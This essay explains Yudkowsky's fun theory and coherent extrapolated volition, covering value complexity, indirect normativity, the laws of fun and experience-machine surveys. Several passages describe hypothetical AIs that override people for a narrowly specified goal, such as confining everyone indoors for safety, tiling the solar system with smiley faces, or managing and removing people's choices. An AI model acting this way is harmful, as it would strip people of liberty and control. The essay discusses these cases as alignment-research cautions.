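# Utopian futures and the combining of human preferences: fun theory and coherent extrapolated volition

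## Two questions about a good future

Fun theory and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) are two ideas about what the world should become if people build very powerful artificial intelligence. Both come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. Fun theory, which he set out in blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009, is about what would keep life worth living once everyone had what they needed. CEV, which he proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is about how to direct an AI towards a future that billions of people with different wishes would want. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the wishes that agree.

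### The basic terms

Both ideas were developed with the prospect of superintelligence in mind, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. It would outperform people at drafting treaties and designing drugs as clearly as a pocket calculator already does at long division.

The alignment target is the goal that builders want such a system to pursue, as distinct from the method of getting it to do so. CEV is one proposed target. Yudkowsky rated choosing a target as moderately difficult, and thought it much harder to design any framework for an AI's goals that doesn't wipe out humanity by default.

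A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Someone thinking about dinner might score curry at 10, pasta at 6 and going hungry at 0. The numbers are useful when the outcome is uncertain. If the curry house has an even chance of being shut, which would mean going hungry, setting out for it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Pasta at home is worth 6, so it is the better choice.

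Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. For example, three flatmates are planning a holiday. Two slightly prefer the coast, and the third has longed for the mountains for years. If they vote, they will go to the coast. If they also weigh how strongly each person feels, they might choose the mountains, but then somebody has to judge whether one person's longing outweighs two people's mild preference.

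### Why a short list of principles falls short

Yudkowsky spent much of his 2004 paper arguing against the obvious way to choose an alignment target, which is to write down some good principles and have the AI follow them. He represented everything a person cares about as one long sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, where x is a possible state of the world and each term scores it on one human drive. He let the sum run to U₂₄₅ as an illustration, though he did think that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even on the generous assumption that giving an AI ten commandments carries over rough copies of the first ten terms, V₁ to V₁₀, V₁ will sometimes differ from U₁, and the other 235 terms will be missing.

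If a value is missing from an AI's utility function, a strong optimiser will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in a value that is listed. Suppose confining everyone indoors adds 1 point of safety, which is listed, and removes 100 points of liberty, which isn't. The people concerned score the change at −99, but the machine scores it at +1 and confines them. Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, whose robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard their freedom. He conceded that the calculation is a simplification, since human minds don't really run on utility functions. He also thought it made most of the proposals he had heard look better than they were, since they usually involved giving the AI ten moral statements without the emotions that let a human reader interpret them sensibly.

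Even one item is hard to write down. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has the word built in, and defining it with other abstract words still leaves those words to be defined, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Shortcuts also go wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that learns to make humans smile ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

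*Complexity of value*, a later reference article on AI alignment, generalises these worries into the thesis that no short program, written once and then left to run without consulting people, would produce good results. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including life, health, friendship, knowledge, adventure and a good reputation. The article argues against shortening the list by, for instance, treating freedom as valuable only because it makes people happy. A weak happiness-maximiser might give people a little more freedom to cheer them up, but a very powerful one could produce more happiness in ways that don't require freedom, such as making a huge number of brains set permanently to maximum happiness.

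The article also argues that value is fragile. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, because the missing part could be the requirement that somebody is conscious to enjoy the result. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how steeply value falls off. The case against compressing human values into a neat formula is also weaker than it looks, because it rests partly on the fact that hardly any 1,000-byte string has a much shorter description, and human values aren't a random string. The article acknowledges that no central proof rules out every simple formula. The failure of past attempts, such as Bentham's reduction of everything to pleasure, is probably better evidence against one.

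The thesis also concerns only an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it, with no further data from humans. Current systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the difficulty of typing "happiness" into code bears on them only indirectly. According to the article, learning carries a different risk. The examples may leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous, and nobody would notice until the AI met a situation unlike any of them. One commenter doubted that the degree of complexity matters much, arguing that even if every human were certain of wanting only diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to a precise definition of that wish. The reply was that complexity still matters for modest jobs, such as getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars.

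### Indirect normativity

Bostrom opens chapter 13 of his book with the worry that even a complete, flawlessly coded list could be a list of mistakes. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations were also confident in their morals, yet sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment, and 150 years before Bostrom wrote, the law of the American South fully supported slavery. The present generation is probably making grave moral errors too, and an AI with a fixed goal and enough power would make them permanent.

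Settling on the correct theory wouldn't be enough either. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, is about as simple as ethical theories get. A programmer implementing it would still have to decide how to weigh intensity against duration, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure, and how to treat a tiny chance of an enormous pleasure. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic.

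Bostrom's response is indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. A diner does something similar when he asks the waiter to bring whatever he would have picked if he had tasted everything on the menu. The builders would rely on a superintelligence for part of the reasoning about what its goals should be, as well as for how to achieve them. Bostrom supports this with the principle of epistemic deference, which holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

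The principle is more persuasive about facts than about goals. A superintelligence may well know which dish the diner would enjoy, but people must first instruct it to find out what he would enjoy, and more intelligence doesn't by itself correct a bad instruction. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

The economist Robin Hanson pressed the same point in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a late-2008 post in which Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them. Hanson wrote that favouring a certain procedure is still favouring something, and that many people would see an AI built to impose it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie into shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie, even if both are doing what they prefer. This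 defends the builder's motives reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer to people who never agreed that he should divide the pie.

### What fun theory describes and what CEV leaves open

CEV is the main example of indirect normativity, in Bostrom's book and elsewhere. Its definition begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Volition means what a person would choose with the relevant facts and time to think, rather than what they ask for now. Extrapolation means working out that choice from a model of the person's mind, and "coherent" means that the AI acts only on wishes that agree with one another. The procedure doesn't specify love, work or adventure, which enter only if people turn out to want them. In Yudkowsky's design on paper, the system should shut itself down if humanity's better-informed wish were to have no such AI running.

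Fun theory is about what a good future would contain, which CEV leaves out. It began as a reply to an old complaint about utopias. *Fun Theory*, an encyclopaedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes George Orwell's remark that Christian writers could never describe a heaven in which an ordinary person actively wanted to be. It adds that people who can't picture a future they would want to live in may lose the motivation to work for one. Yudkowsky called the alternative "eutopia", a better world that people would actually enjoy, and published a post on visualising it on 16 December 2008. He began the theory itself in the next day's post. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, that post attributes part of the trouble to a habit of imagining a single moment of good news, such as hearing that you never have to work again, when you should imagine a typical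 moment of daily life ten years later. He published a guide to the whole series on 25 January 2009 and a list of thirty-one "laws of fun" the day after.

Fun theory is one man's account of what makes a human life good, and readers can argue with it as they would with any essay on happiness. It does not aggregate people's preferences. Its author didn't survey anyone, and it has no rule for what should happen when a hermit and a party-goer want different worlds.

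Both ideas do come from the argument about lists. *The Fun Theory Sequence*, the page that collects the posts, describes them as part of the complexity of value thesis, and we would expect a long list of separate ingredients if that thesis is true. But Yudkowsky had already said that nobody should build an AI around such a list.

### The starting procedure and the Nice Place to Live

He could hold both positions because the 2004 paper distinguished CEV from a "Nice Place To Live". CEV was to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what solution humanity wants. It might then rewrite itself or give way to something else entirely, perhaps a constitution. A "Nice Place To Live" is a world that people might settle in afterwards. CEV is like the rules of debate at a constitutional convention, which delegates need before they begin but which should not dictate what the constitution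 says.

In the good future Yudkowsky pictured, an AI would choose a set of background rules small enough for a person to learn, and wouldn't optimise every detail of individual lives. These rules would be something like laws of nature. The present rule, under which people age, weaken and die, seemed to him the opposite of what he would prefer.

He also admitted in the paper that he had conflated the two purposes when he first wrote it, and that the text was out of date within two days. The correction changed the proposal. His draft, for example, had required more agreement for an AI to steer humanity towards a specific future than to rule one out. He now saw such rules as belonging to the Nice Place to Live, and would admit them to the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct it. He reasoned that a requirement to compromise is nearly impossible to remove if people must compromise on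 how to remove it.

He gave seven reasons for keeping guesses about the good life out of the starting procedure. Some are practical, such as that extra rules make the system harder to build and every guess is another chance of error. The guesses are also only means to an end, and they matter only if humanity wants to live inside its own extrapolated wishes, which it may not. He also argued that a decent procedure must be able to derive good rules for itself, so leaving one out should do little harm, whereas a bad rule in the foundations may be very hard to remove. This reasoning depends on the procedure working. If it can't derive the protections people would want, the system will lack them, because nobody has put them in by hand.

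The seventh reason was that such guesses are "too much fun to speculate about". He took this seriously enough to bar members of SL4, an online mailing list, from arguing about what CEV would produce unless they donated to the Singularity Institute, his research organisation. A donation of $10 allowed 48 hours of argument, $50 allowed a month, $200 allowed a year, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence.

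By late 2008 Yudkowsky was describing good futures in public himself. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he sketched the future he preferred, in which a superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears when nobody needs it. But he wrote that he was "barred from programming any such consideration directly" into the AI.

The two questions aren't completely separate, though. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that different starting procedures might settle into different end states, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live." Checking whether that has happened requires some idea of what makes a place nice.

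## Fun theory and what keeps life worth living

Orwell criticized fictional utopias as well as heaven. In an essay that Yudkowsky quoted in *Eutopia is Scary* (January 2009), Orwell discussed the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, whose lives are free of quarrels and insecurity but also lack passion. He found them dreary and thought they cared chiefly about avoiding fuss, like the inhabitants of various other utopias.

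The complaint that utopia would be boring also arises outside literature. According to the LessWrong entry *Fun Theory*, conservatives routinely treat endless boredom as a decisive argument against research on extending life. A later essay, *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, suggests that written utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Yudkowsky mainly addressed the dullness, and came to think a good future should seem somewhat alien.

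### The test of the ordinary day

Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* opens with his test for a utopia, which is to picture an ordinary day after people have adapted to it. Streets of gold would delight an exhausted peasant at first but might be boring two months later. In the second law, he warns against activities that people feel they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns forever.

A commenter who had spent two years at bible college objected that the hymns come from an earlier part of Revelation, set during the apocalypse, and that the Bible says little about daily life in heaven. The test therefore counts against a popular picture of heaven more than against scripture. It also has a weakness, because somebody who hasn't adapted has to guess how adapting would feel. The remaining laws are largely Yudkowsky's guesses about which pleasures would last.

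### Challenge in place of drudgery

Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (December 2008) extends the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. In this scenario, the games require effort, so somebody writes software to play the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy in the first place, and eventually the player just stares at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

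A computer game is synthetic work that people pay for because they enjoy the effort. Yudkowsky concluded that a good future should clear away low-quality work to make room for high-quality work, and that its inhabitants need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve. He made an exception for emergencies. If a researcher has worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars, the researcher should take it, because the patients' suffering outweighs any fun the work provided. But curing cancer can't give a civilisation a permanent purpose, because the work ends once a cure is found.

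One commenter doubted that the pursuit adds anything to the result, because memories of the past are part of a person's present state. On that view, a world where everyone remembers a great struggle is as good as one where it happened. Yudkowsky answers that people can care about things outside their own heads. In a race, it matters to him that the other runners are real and that he could lose to them, and an implanted memory of a race would involve no real runners and no chance of losing. Readers who think that only experience has value will reject this answer, and will have to reject much of fun theory too.

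### Novelty and the speed of learning

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer, who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and looks forward to reaching 200,000. He loves the work because a program attached to his mind gives him new passions at random intervals. He previously wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying. He wrote in *Complex Novelty* that Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328.

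He explained the mechanism with a Rubik's Cube. A novice who solves one learns some general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second scrambled cube may still be fun, but those ideas are no longer new. Even a larger cube offers less to learn than the first one did, because most of the lessons carry over. Learning is fun, but it leaves fewer new things to learn, and a mind that generalises quickly runs out of them sooner. Chimpanzees, for example, can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human.

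The problems a mind can enjoy lie between the trivial and the impossible. A chimpanzee, for example, can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. As a mind's skill grows, some problems become too easy to hold its interest and others come within reach. Someone who has solved the cube is better placed to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Yudkowsky expected a growing intelligence to gain more enjoyable problems than it lost. He therefore wanted people to become smarter over time, but slowly enough to make sense of what they had already learned.

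In his rough calculation, the number of problems a mind can represent grows something like 2ᴺ, where N loosely stands for the mind's size. If the number of enjoyable problems grows only like N², there are 100 enjoyable problems out of 1,024 at N = 10, and 10,000 out of about 10³⁰ at N = 100. The number of enjoyable problems grows a hundredfold, even though their share of the total shrinks to almost nothing.

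The N² figure is a supposition, though, and the argument also depends on how fast the mind solves its problems. If the larger mind works a thousand times faster, a hundredfold supply of problems runs out in a tenth of the time. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, an early version of these ideas, Yudkowsky (2002) acknowledged that he lacked the mathematics to prove how fun grows with intelligence.

Yudkowsky used the Busy Beaver problem as evidence that deep insights never run out. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, with N internal states can run before stopping. The answers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can calculate the whole series, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in new ways that no earlier lesson covers. Yudkowsky called this suggestive rather than conclusive, and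 he could see why someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had been working on a related idea since 1990. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes fun as a reward for creating or discovering surprising patterns that improve prediction or data compression. On this definition, the table legs are dull because Peer can already predict them, and random noise is dull because it has no pattern to find. The theory supports Yudkowsky's account of how learning uses up fun, but it doesn't show that the supply of fun is endless.

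Some readers thought he put too much weight on learning. One wondered why he would carve only a single leg, when four would make a table, and asked for respect for the pleasure of making things. Another pointed out that if people could copy insights directly from brain to brain, a discovery would be new only if nobody had made it before. The natural problems might then run out, and solving another arbitrary mathematical puzzle would be no better than carving another leg.

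In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky looked for novelty in activities between the very basic, such as breathing, and the very general, such as caring about other minds. He exempted both extremes from the need for novelty. He acknowledged that human boredom probably doesn't work this way at present, but he was asking how it should work, so an experiment on present-day boredom wouldn't settle the question.

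### Strength, improvement and other people

Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas people today depend on tools they couldn't make and don't understand. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, present civilisation needs specialists, but a richer one could give people time to acquire new strengths of their own. Yudkowsky wanted the inhabitants of a good future to seem more formidable than we are. He also thought it isn't always kind to tell people truths they could have discovered for themselves.

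Alicorn, a LessWrong contributor, found this law among the least appealing in *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012). She asked what happens to someone who wants to play the flute today but doesn't plan to whittle one until the seventeenth century of their life. She did not want to eat bugs for fifty years while working out how to fire a cooking pot. She also pointed out that hunter-gatherers ate food that others in their band had gathered and listened to music that others played.

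Other laws deal with change over a lifetime. People get used to improvements, so a new sports car seems ordinary after a month. Yudkowsky's remedy was for each person's life to keep getting better. A reader of *Continuous Improvement* objected that habituation, or getting used to good things, is different from boredom and may not be worth keeping. A bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, but a habituated person no longer feels pleased even when given a new one each day. If habituation is a separate mechanism, people might be able to weaken it without losing their appetite for novelty, and a life that stayed equally wonderful would be just as good as one that kept improving. Alicorn similarly asked what was wrong with being wonderful all the time.

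Yudkowsky also wanted people to look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they would be. He compared a world where people openly discuss the abilities that come with age to one where older people refuse to. The secretive world seemed more alive to him. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Alicorn's post, preferred the open one because reality already supplies plenty of surprises and he didn't want to be treated like a pet cat.

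Events should also have lasting consequences. Yudkowsky thought that playing one excellent video game after another doesn't add up to a life story, because nothing in one game matters in the next. A commenter replied that players can carry lessons from game to game and talk about them afterwards. This correction is fair and suggests that the problem is the lack of connection between the games rather than their being virtual.

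Yudkowsky's laws about social life start from the small groups in which humans evolved. In a band of about fifty, many people could be the best at something and have some say in decisions, but someone who compares himself with billions of others will nearly always lose. He also warned against supplying people with artificially perfect partners, because other human minds are among the most complicated and sympathetic things in anyone's life, and dealing with them less would make life simpler in a bad way.

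In a good world, few people would need rescuing, so it would be harder to find meaningful ways to be kind. In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested that help could still be worth giving if a loved one badly wanted something she couldn't get alone, such as a kingdom in the online game *EverQuest*. For the help to matter, she would have to be unhappy without it. He wasn't sure that anyone should preserve unhappiness for this purpose, and hoped for a better solution. By 2009 he was content for people to care about friends, common projects and high ideals without anyone being in danger.

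### Options that harm by being there

An extra option can't hurt a perfectly rational agent, which can always turn it down. In *Harmful Options* (December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that extra options can hurt humans. He drew on *The Paradox of Choice*, by the psychologist Barry Schwartz, and on findings that a loss hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen others, instead of just one on a menu of two.

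This is the weaker part of his case. A commenter reported in 2009 that research had found no significant effect of this kind, and by 2014 the dispute was prominent enough that Schwartz addressed it himself in *Is the famous 'paradox of choice' a myth?*

The stronger part of the argument doesn't depend on the number of desserts. Yudkowsky imagined a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy to the goal and gives the player all the same rewards. Even a player who never uses it knows that each hard-won step was unnecessary. Readers recognised the problem from real games. One described *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where ventilation shafts bypass nearly every obstacle, and another was always tempted to lower the difficulty in *Skyrim*. These are anecdotes, but they concern the situation he described.

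In the extreme case, people always have access to overwhelmingly pleasurable drugs or a perfect virtual world, and one weak moment is enough to ruin a very long life. Yudkowsky suggested locking dangerous options rather than forbidding them all, with harder locks on more dangerous options, so that anyone able to open a lock would understand what was behind it.

Yudkowsky was cautious about removing the temptation by altering people. As Peer shows, a mind that can rewrite its tastes can learn to love anything. Yudkowsky advised changing surroundings before minds, and making small mental changes before large ones. He took a similar approach to pain, and considered either abolishing it or keeping penalties in proportion, so that touching a hot stove causes a blister but two seconds of inattention can't put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

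### Stable rules instead of managed lives

*Free to Optimize* (January 2009) deals with the problem that a superintelligence could follow every law described so far and still run people's lives for them. Yudkowsky had once thought it foolish for courts to follow old precedents when later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned that judges don't have to perfect the life of each person who comes before them, and that precedent makes the law predictable, so people can plan around it.

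He then considered an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the missing $250. By simple arithmetic, she earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, she would have had $1,000,000 without working at all. If it instead gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves, she ends up with $1,999,750 if she works and $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so her work makes more difference to how much she has when the gift is larger.

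However, the flat gift loses this advantage if the AI chose it because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. Her freedom then seems to depend on the AI's reasoning, even when the gift is the same. Yudkowsky accepted this, on the grounds that people sometimes care how an outcome comes about. A commenter put it more simply by asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. The answer accounts for most of the difference without inspecting the AI's thoughts.

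Help can also do harm when people rely on it. Yudkowsky gave the example of children with a hundred million dollars in trust, some of whom never become strong because they don't need to. A superintelligence could pretend that no help was coming, but he objected that people may want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

His solution, which he had favoured since 2004, was a world with better background rules that stay the same for everyone. People can learn how such rules work and use them, as they do with gravity when they build aeroplanes, instead of praying to be spared. He thought modern legal systems failed by this standard, and proposed that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

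One reader suspected that the rules people actually want would be too complicated to work like gravity. Applying a rule against crippling accidents, for instance, requires recognising what counts as a person and an accident, which might take an intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict judges quite well, even though judges are complicated, because people and judges reason in similar ways. This answers the worry about predictability, but people would still live under an intelligent enforcer if the rules needed one.

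### Why a better world would shock us

Yudkowsky also thought that a future designed to reassure its author would probably be a poor one. If Benjamin Franklin arrived in the early twenty-first century, he might agree that life had improved, but parts of it would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. The present looks normal to us because we grew up in it. A world that had improved as much again should shock us in a similar way, even if nothing were secretly wrong with it.

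One commenter asked how anyone could know that the changes were improvements, since Franklin might be horrified by modern things that really are horrifying. Another suggested sorting his reactions by cause. Nuclear weapons would alarm him because they are dangerous, and gay marriage would alarm him because of a taboo that has since largely faded. A third pointed out that people who hold such a taboo usually regard it as one of their deepest values. The comparison with Franklin persuades those who already believe that morals have improved.

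Shock is a bad guide to what is good. Yudkowsky wrote that most possible changes make things worse, and he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying fallacies. A real improvement may well shock people, but most disasters do too. The idea that a better future would be shocking is more useful as a check on authors, because someone who imagines an ideal world that offends none of their own opinions has probably just written those opinions down.

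*Building Weirdtopia*, published the same day, turns this into an exercise. Yudkowsky writes down a utopia and a dystopia, which both confirm what he already believed, and then looks for a third world that is strange and arguably better than the utopia. His utopia for science was a well-educated public that adores its scientists, and his dystopia was a ban on stem-cell research. In his "weirdtopia", people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprise. They join research groups through fearsome initiation rituals, and someone who knows only elementary science may have discovered all of it personally.

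He disliked the idea at first, but after imagining such a world for a while he began to wonder whether textbooks really do take the fun out of science. He may have found a better idea, or people may come to like whatever they imagine for long enough. He partly suspected the second explanation, since he warned that detailed daydreams of a better world can be dangerously seductive. He added that some existing opinions are correct, and that originality is a goal for literature rather than for science.

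A recent essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, argues that our more enlightened descendants would find any utopia we designed today abhorrent, just as we recoil from many past utopias. It is more cautious than Yudkowsky's exercise, since it advises against aiming at a particular ideal society.

### A comfortable world, revised

Suppose a woman who loves boats lives in a world of effortless comfort, where her house produces a finished yacht whenever she asks. An AI adjusts the wind so that she wins every race, her companion is an artificial man designed to agree with her, and each week she starts again in a new virtual sea where nobody remembers the last one. She is delighted in her first month, but applying the test of the ordinary day means considering what her life would be like on a Tuesday ten years later.

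Under the challenge law, she no longer gets guaranteed victories or finished yachts. The house still does the laundry and cures her illnesses, because nobody misses laundry and illness is an emergency. She builds the boats with tools she understands, so that she lives by her own strength. The novelty law rules out a thousand identical hulls, so she moves on to stranger waters and harder designs as she learns. Over the centuries, her mind grows enough to tackle designs she couldn't once have followed. Each decade is better than the last, and older builders won't tell her what comes after the designs she knows.

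Consequences now last instead of resetting each week. If she wrecks a boat, it stays wrecked, and the neighbour who towed her home remembers it. She races against fifty people in her own harbour instead of being ranked among billions, and her companion is a human being who sometimes hates sailing. The button that would carry her straight to the finish line is gone, or takes so much skill to reach that she no longer needs it. If she is lonely, the AI looks for a way to change the harbour's layout before anyone considers changing her brain.

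The AI also stops adjusting the wind, so the weather follows fixed laws that she can study, except that a capsize can't kill or maim her. Finally, the harbour has customs that would have appalled her when she arrived. Perhaps nobody may publish a boat design, and each builder must rediscover how a keel works.

This is a better life by Yudkowsky's standards, and many people would probably agree. But the revision assumed that she enjoys building boats. If she only ever wanted to sail them, half of these changes have made her life worse.

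### Where the laws collide

The clearest conflict among Yudkowsky's laws of fun is over removing harmful options. Under one law, people should make their own destinies. Under another, some options do harm merely by being available. But removing an option is a way of steering someone's life. When a commenter asked whom we should trust to remove our choices, Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He considered parents and children an exception, and left open whether a far wiser being would be another.

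Fixed rules reduce the conflict but don't remove it. They help because a law of nature that makes the shortcut impossible applies to everyone. But Alicorn observed that in a designed universe, people who can't have something will know that it is somebody's fault. She had resented pointless schoolwork for the same reason, and she expected to resent any difficulty that an AI could remove but chose to leave in place.

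Surprise interferes with planning, since people can't plan for improvements that others keep secret from them. The law that people should grow smarter is hard to reconcile with the advice to leave minds alone, unless the changes come very slowly. Alicorn also noticed that Yudkowsky proposed nudging men's attributes and women's desires closer together just before he advised trying changes to the environment first. In three minutes she thought of several environmental alternatives, including perfect contraception and better information about sex. Yudkowsky ended the list by leaving the laws' "simultaneous solution" as an exercise for the reader, so he hadn't claimed that they fit together.

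### Whose fun the laws describe

Some of the laws apply only to fiction, and Yudkowsky usually said so. He left open whether real people should abolish pain, but thought a story couldn't abolish it. Real people might also change their emotions to stop minding being overshadowed by superior machines, but a story for present-day readers has to keep such machines out of the way.

A life can be dull to read about without being dull to live. *How The EthiSizer Almost Broke Story*, an essay about a fictional all-seeing AI, confuses the two when it asks who would want to watch a world without war or theft, "let alone" live in it. A commenter on Alicorn's post pointed out that a third world war is an exciting way to resolve an international conflict in fiction, while a good way in reality is months of trade talks about a boring document. He added that people in real utopias would spend hundreds of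 hours watching videos of kittens, which no literary utopia mentions.

In 2002 Yudkowsky had gone further, saying that nobody could make daily life after the Singularity enjoyable for present-day readers, because human emotions evolved for a hostile universe. If he was right, the ordinary-day test is less reliable than it looks. It depends on those same emotions, so a life that bores us when we imagine it might still suit the person living it.

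The laws don't describe all possible minds either. The 2002 essay assumed that people would keep part of their human mental architecture forever, and called its own argument "rather shaky" for that reason. *Fun Theory* also aims to serve the values humans already have rather than invent new ones. The novelty law seems most likely to apply more widely, because any learner benefits from patterns it hasn't yet mastered. But a machine built to mine gold could explore new seams for purely practical reasons, without ever getting bored of gold.

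Alicorn's main objection was that humans differ more than Yudkowsky's laws allow. She wanted comfort, information on request and no secrets about her future, and she doubted that any list could satisfy everybody. Some of her disagreements with Yudkowsky are smaller than they look. Readers pointed out that he had preferred the savanna only to a windowless office, and she didn't mind finding unexpected blueberries at a market. Others are real, such as her dislike of the secretive world, which at least two commenters shared. One of them was surprised that anybody could prefer it. A handful of forum readers can't show how common such tastes are, and experiments that ask people about their ideal lives are better suited to that.

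Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, gave the best reply. He said that Alicorn had mistaken the laws for rules that an AI would enforce, when the posts are meant to train readers to notice flaws in proposed utopias that they would otherwise overlook. He saw the trouble she found with the list as a reason not to program any such list into a machine, which fits Yudkowsky's refusal to build guesses about the good life into an AI. On this reading, the designer of the comfortable world can use the laws to foresee that its sailor will get bored, but not to decide whether she should have to build her own boat.

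## What people say they want from an ideal life

Many of the laws of fun assume that people care about things beyond their own experiences. Philosophers have argued about that assumption since the 1970s, and since about 2010 they have also run surveys on it.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives its user any experience she wants. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, but while she is inside she doesn't know this and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out and help. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that something matters to them besides how life feels.

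Nozick suggested that people want to do things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He then imagined further machines to satisfy these wants. One turns the user into whoever she would like to be, and another produces in the real world any result she would have brought about. He still found them disturbing because they live people's lives for them, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about a superintelligence that manages everyone.

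Philosophers long treated the experience machine thought experiment as a decisive argument against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says the argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, and the best explanation is supposed to be that contact with reality is valuable in itself. The surveys test whether something else explains the refusals better.

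When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original experience machine question to 79 people, 84% refused to plug in. But about a third of those who refused had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% said roughly that it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

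### Starting inside the machine

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates whether they would want to be unplugged if they learned that their whole lives had been a computer program. When told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. Only 13% did when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

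De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. His evidence is thin because each group had only 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated another objection, that the reversed story has its own status quo bias because the machine is now the familiar life.

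Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked 82 people to advise a hypothetical stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and must now choose one for good. Nearly all of the stranger's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. 54.5% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who accepted Nozick's offer.

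Status quo bias probably accounts for only part of that rise. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the slides for a later talk, divides the difference of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Tidying up irrelevant details in the story added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and real life added the last 12. Choosing for a stranger may also make people less attached to the life they have, but even then the bias explains at most 24 of the 40 points.

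Rowland noticed that Boris would be much happier in the machine. Somebody who values reality could still send him there for the extra happiness, just as she might give up some freedom for much better health. So Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally long and happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

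The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this study as badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limit is that choosing reality in his story meant giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters could choose it just in case.

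The responses to the two versions of Boris's story are fairly compatible. Most people seem to care about something besides how life feels, but a small majority would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. De Brigard (2025) says in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that status quo bias and risk aversion influence people's choices. But neither factor explains why nearly everyone chose reality for Boris when happiness was equal, so the chapter's title is stronger than the surveys support.

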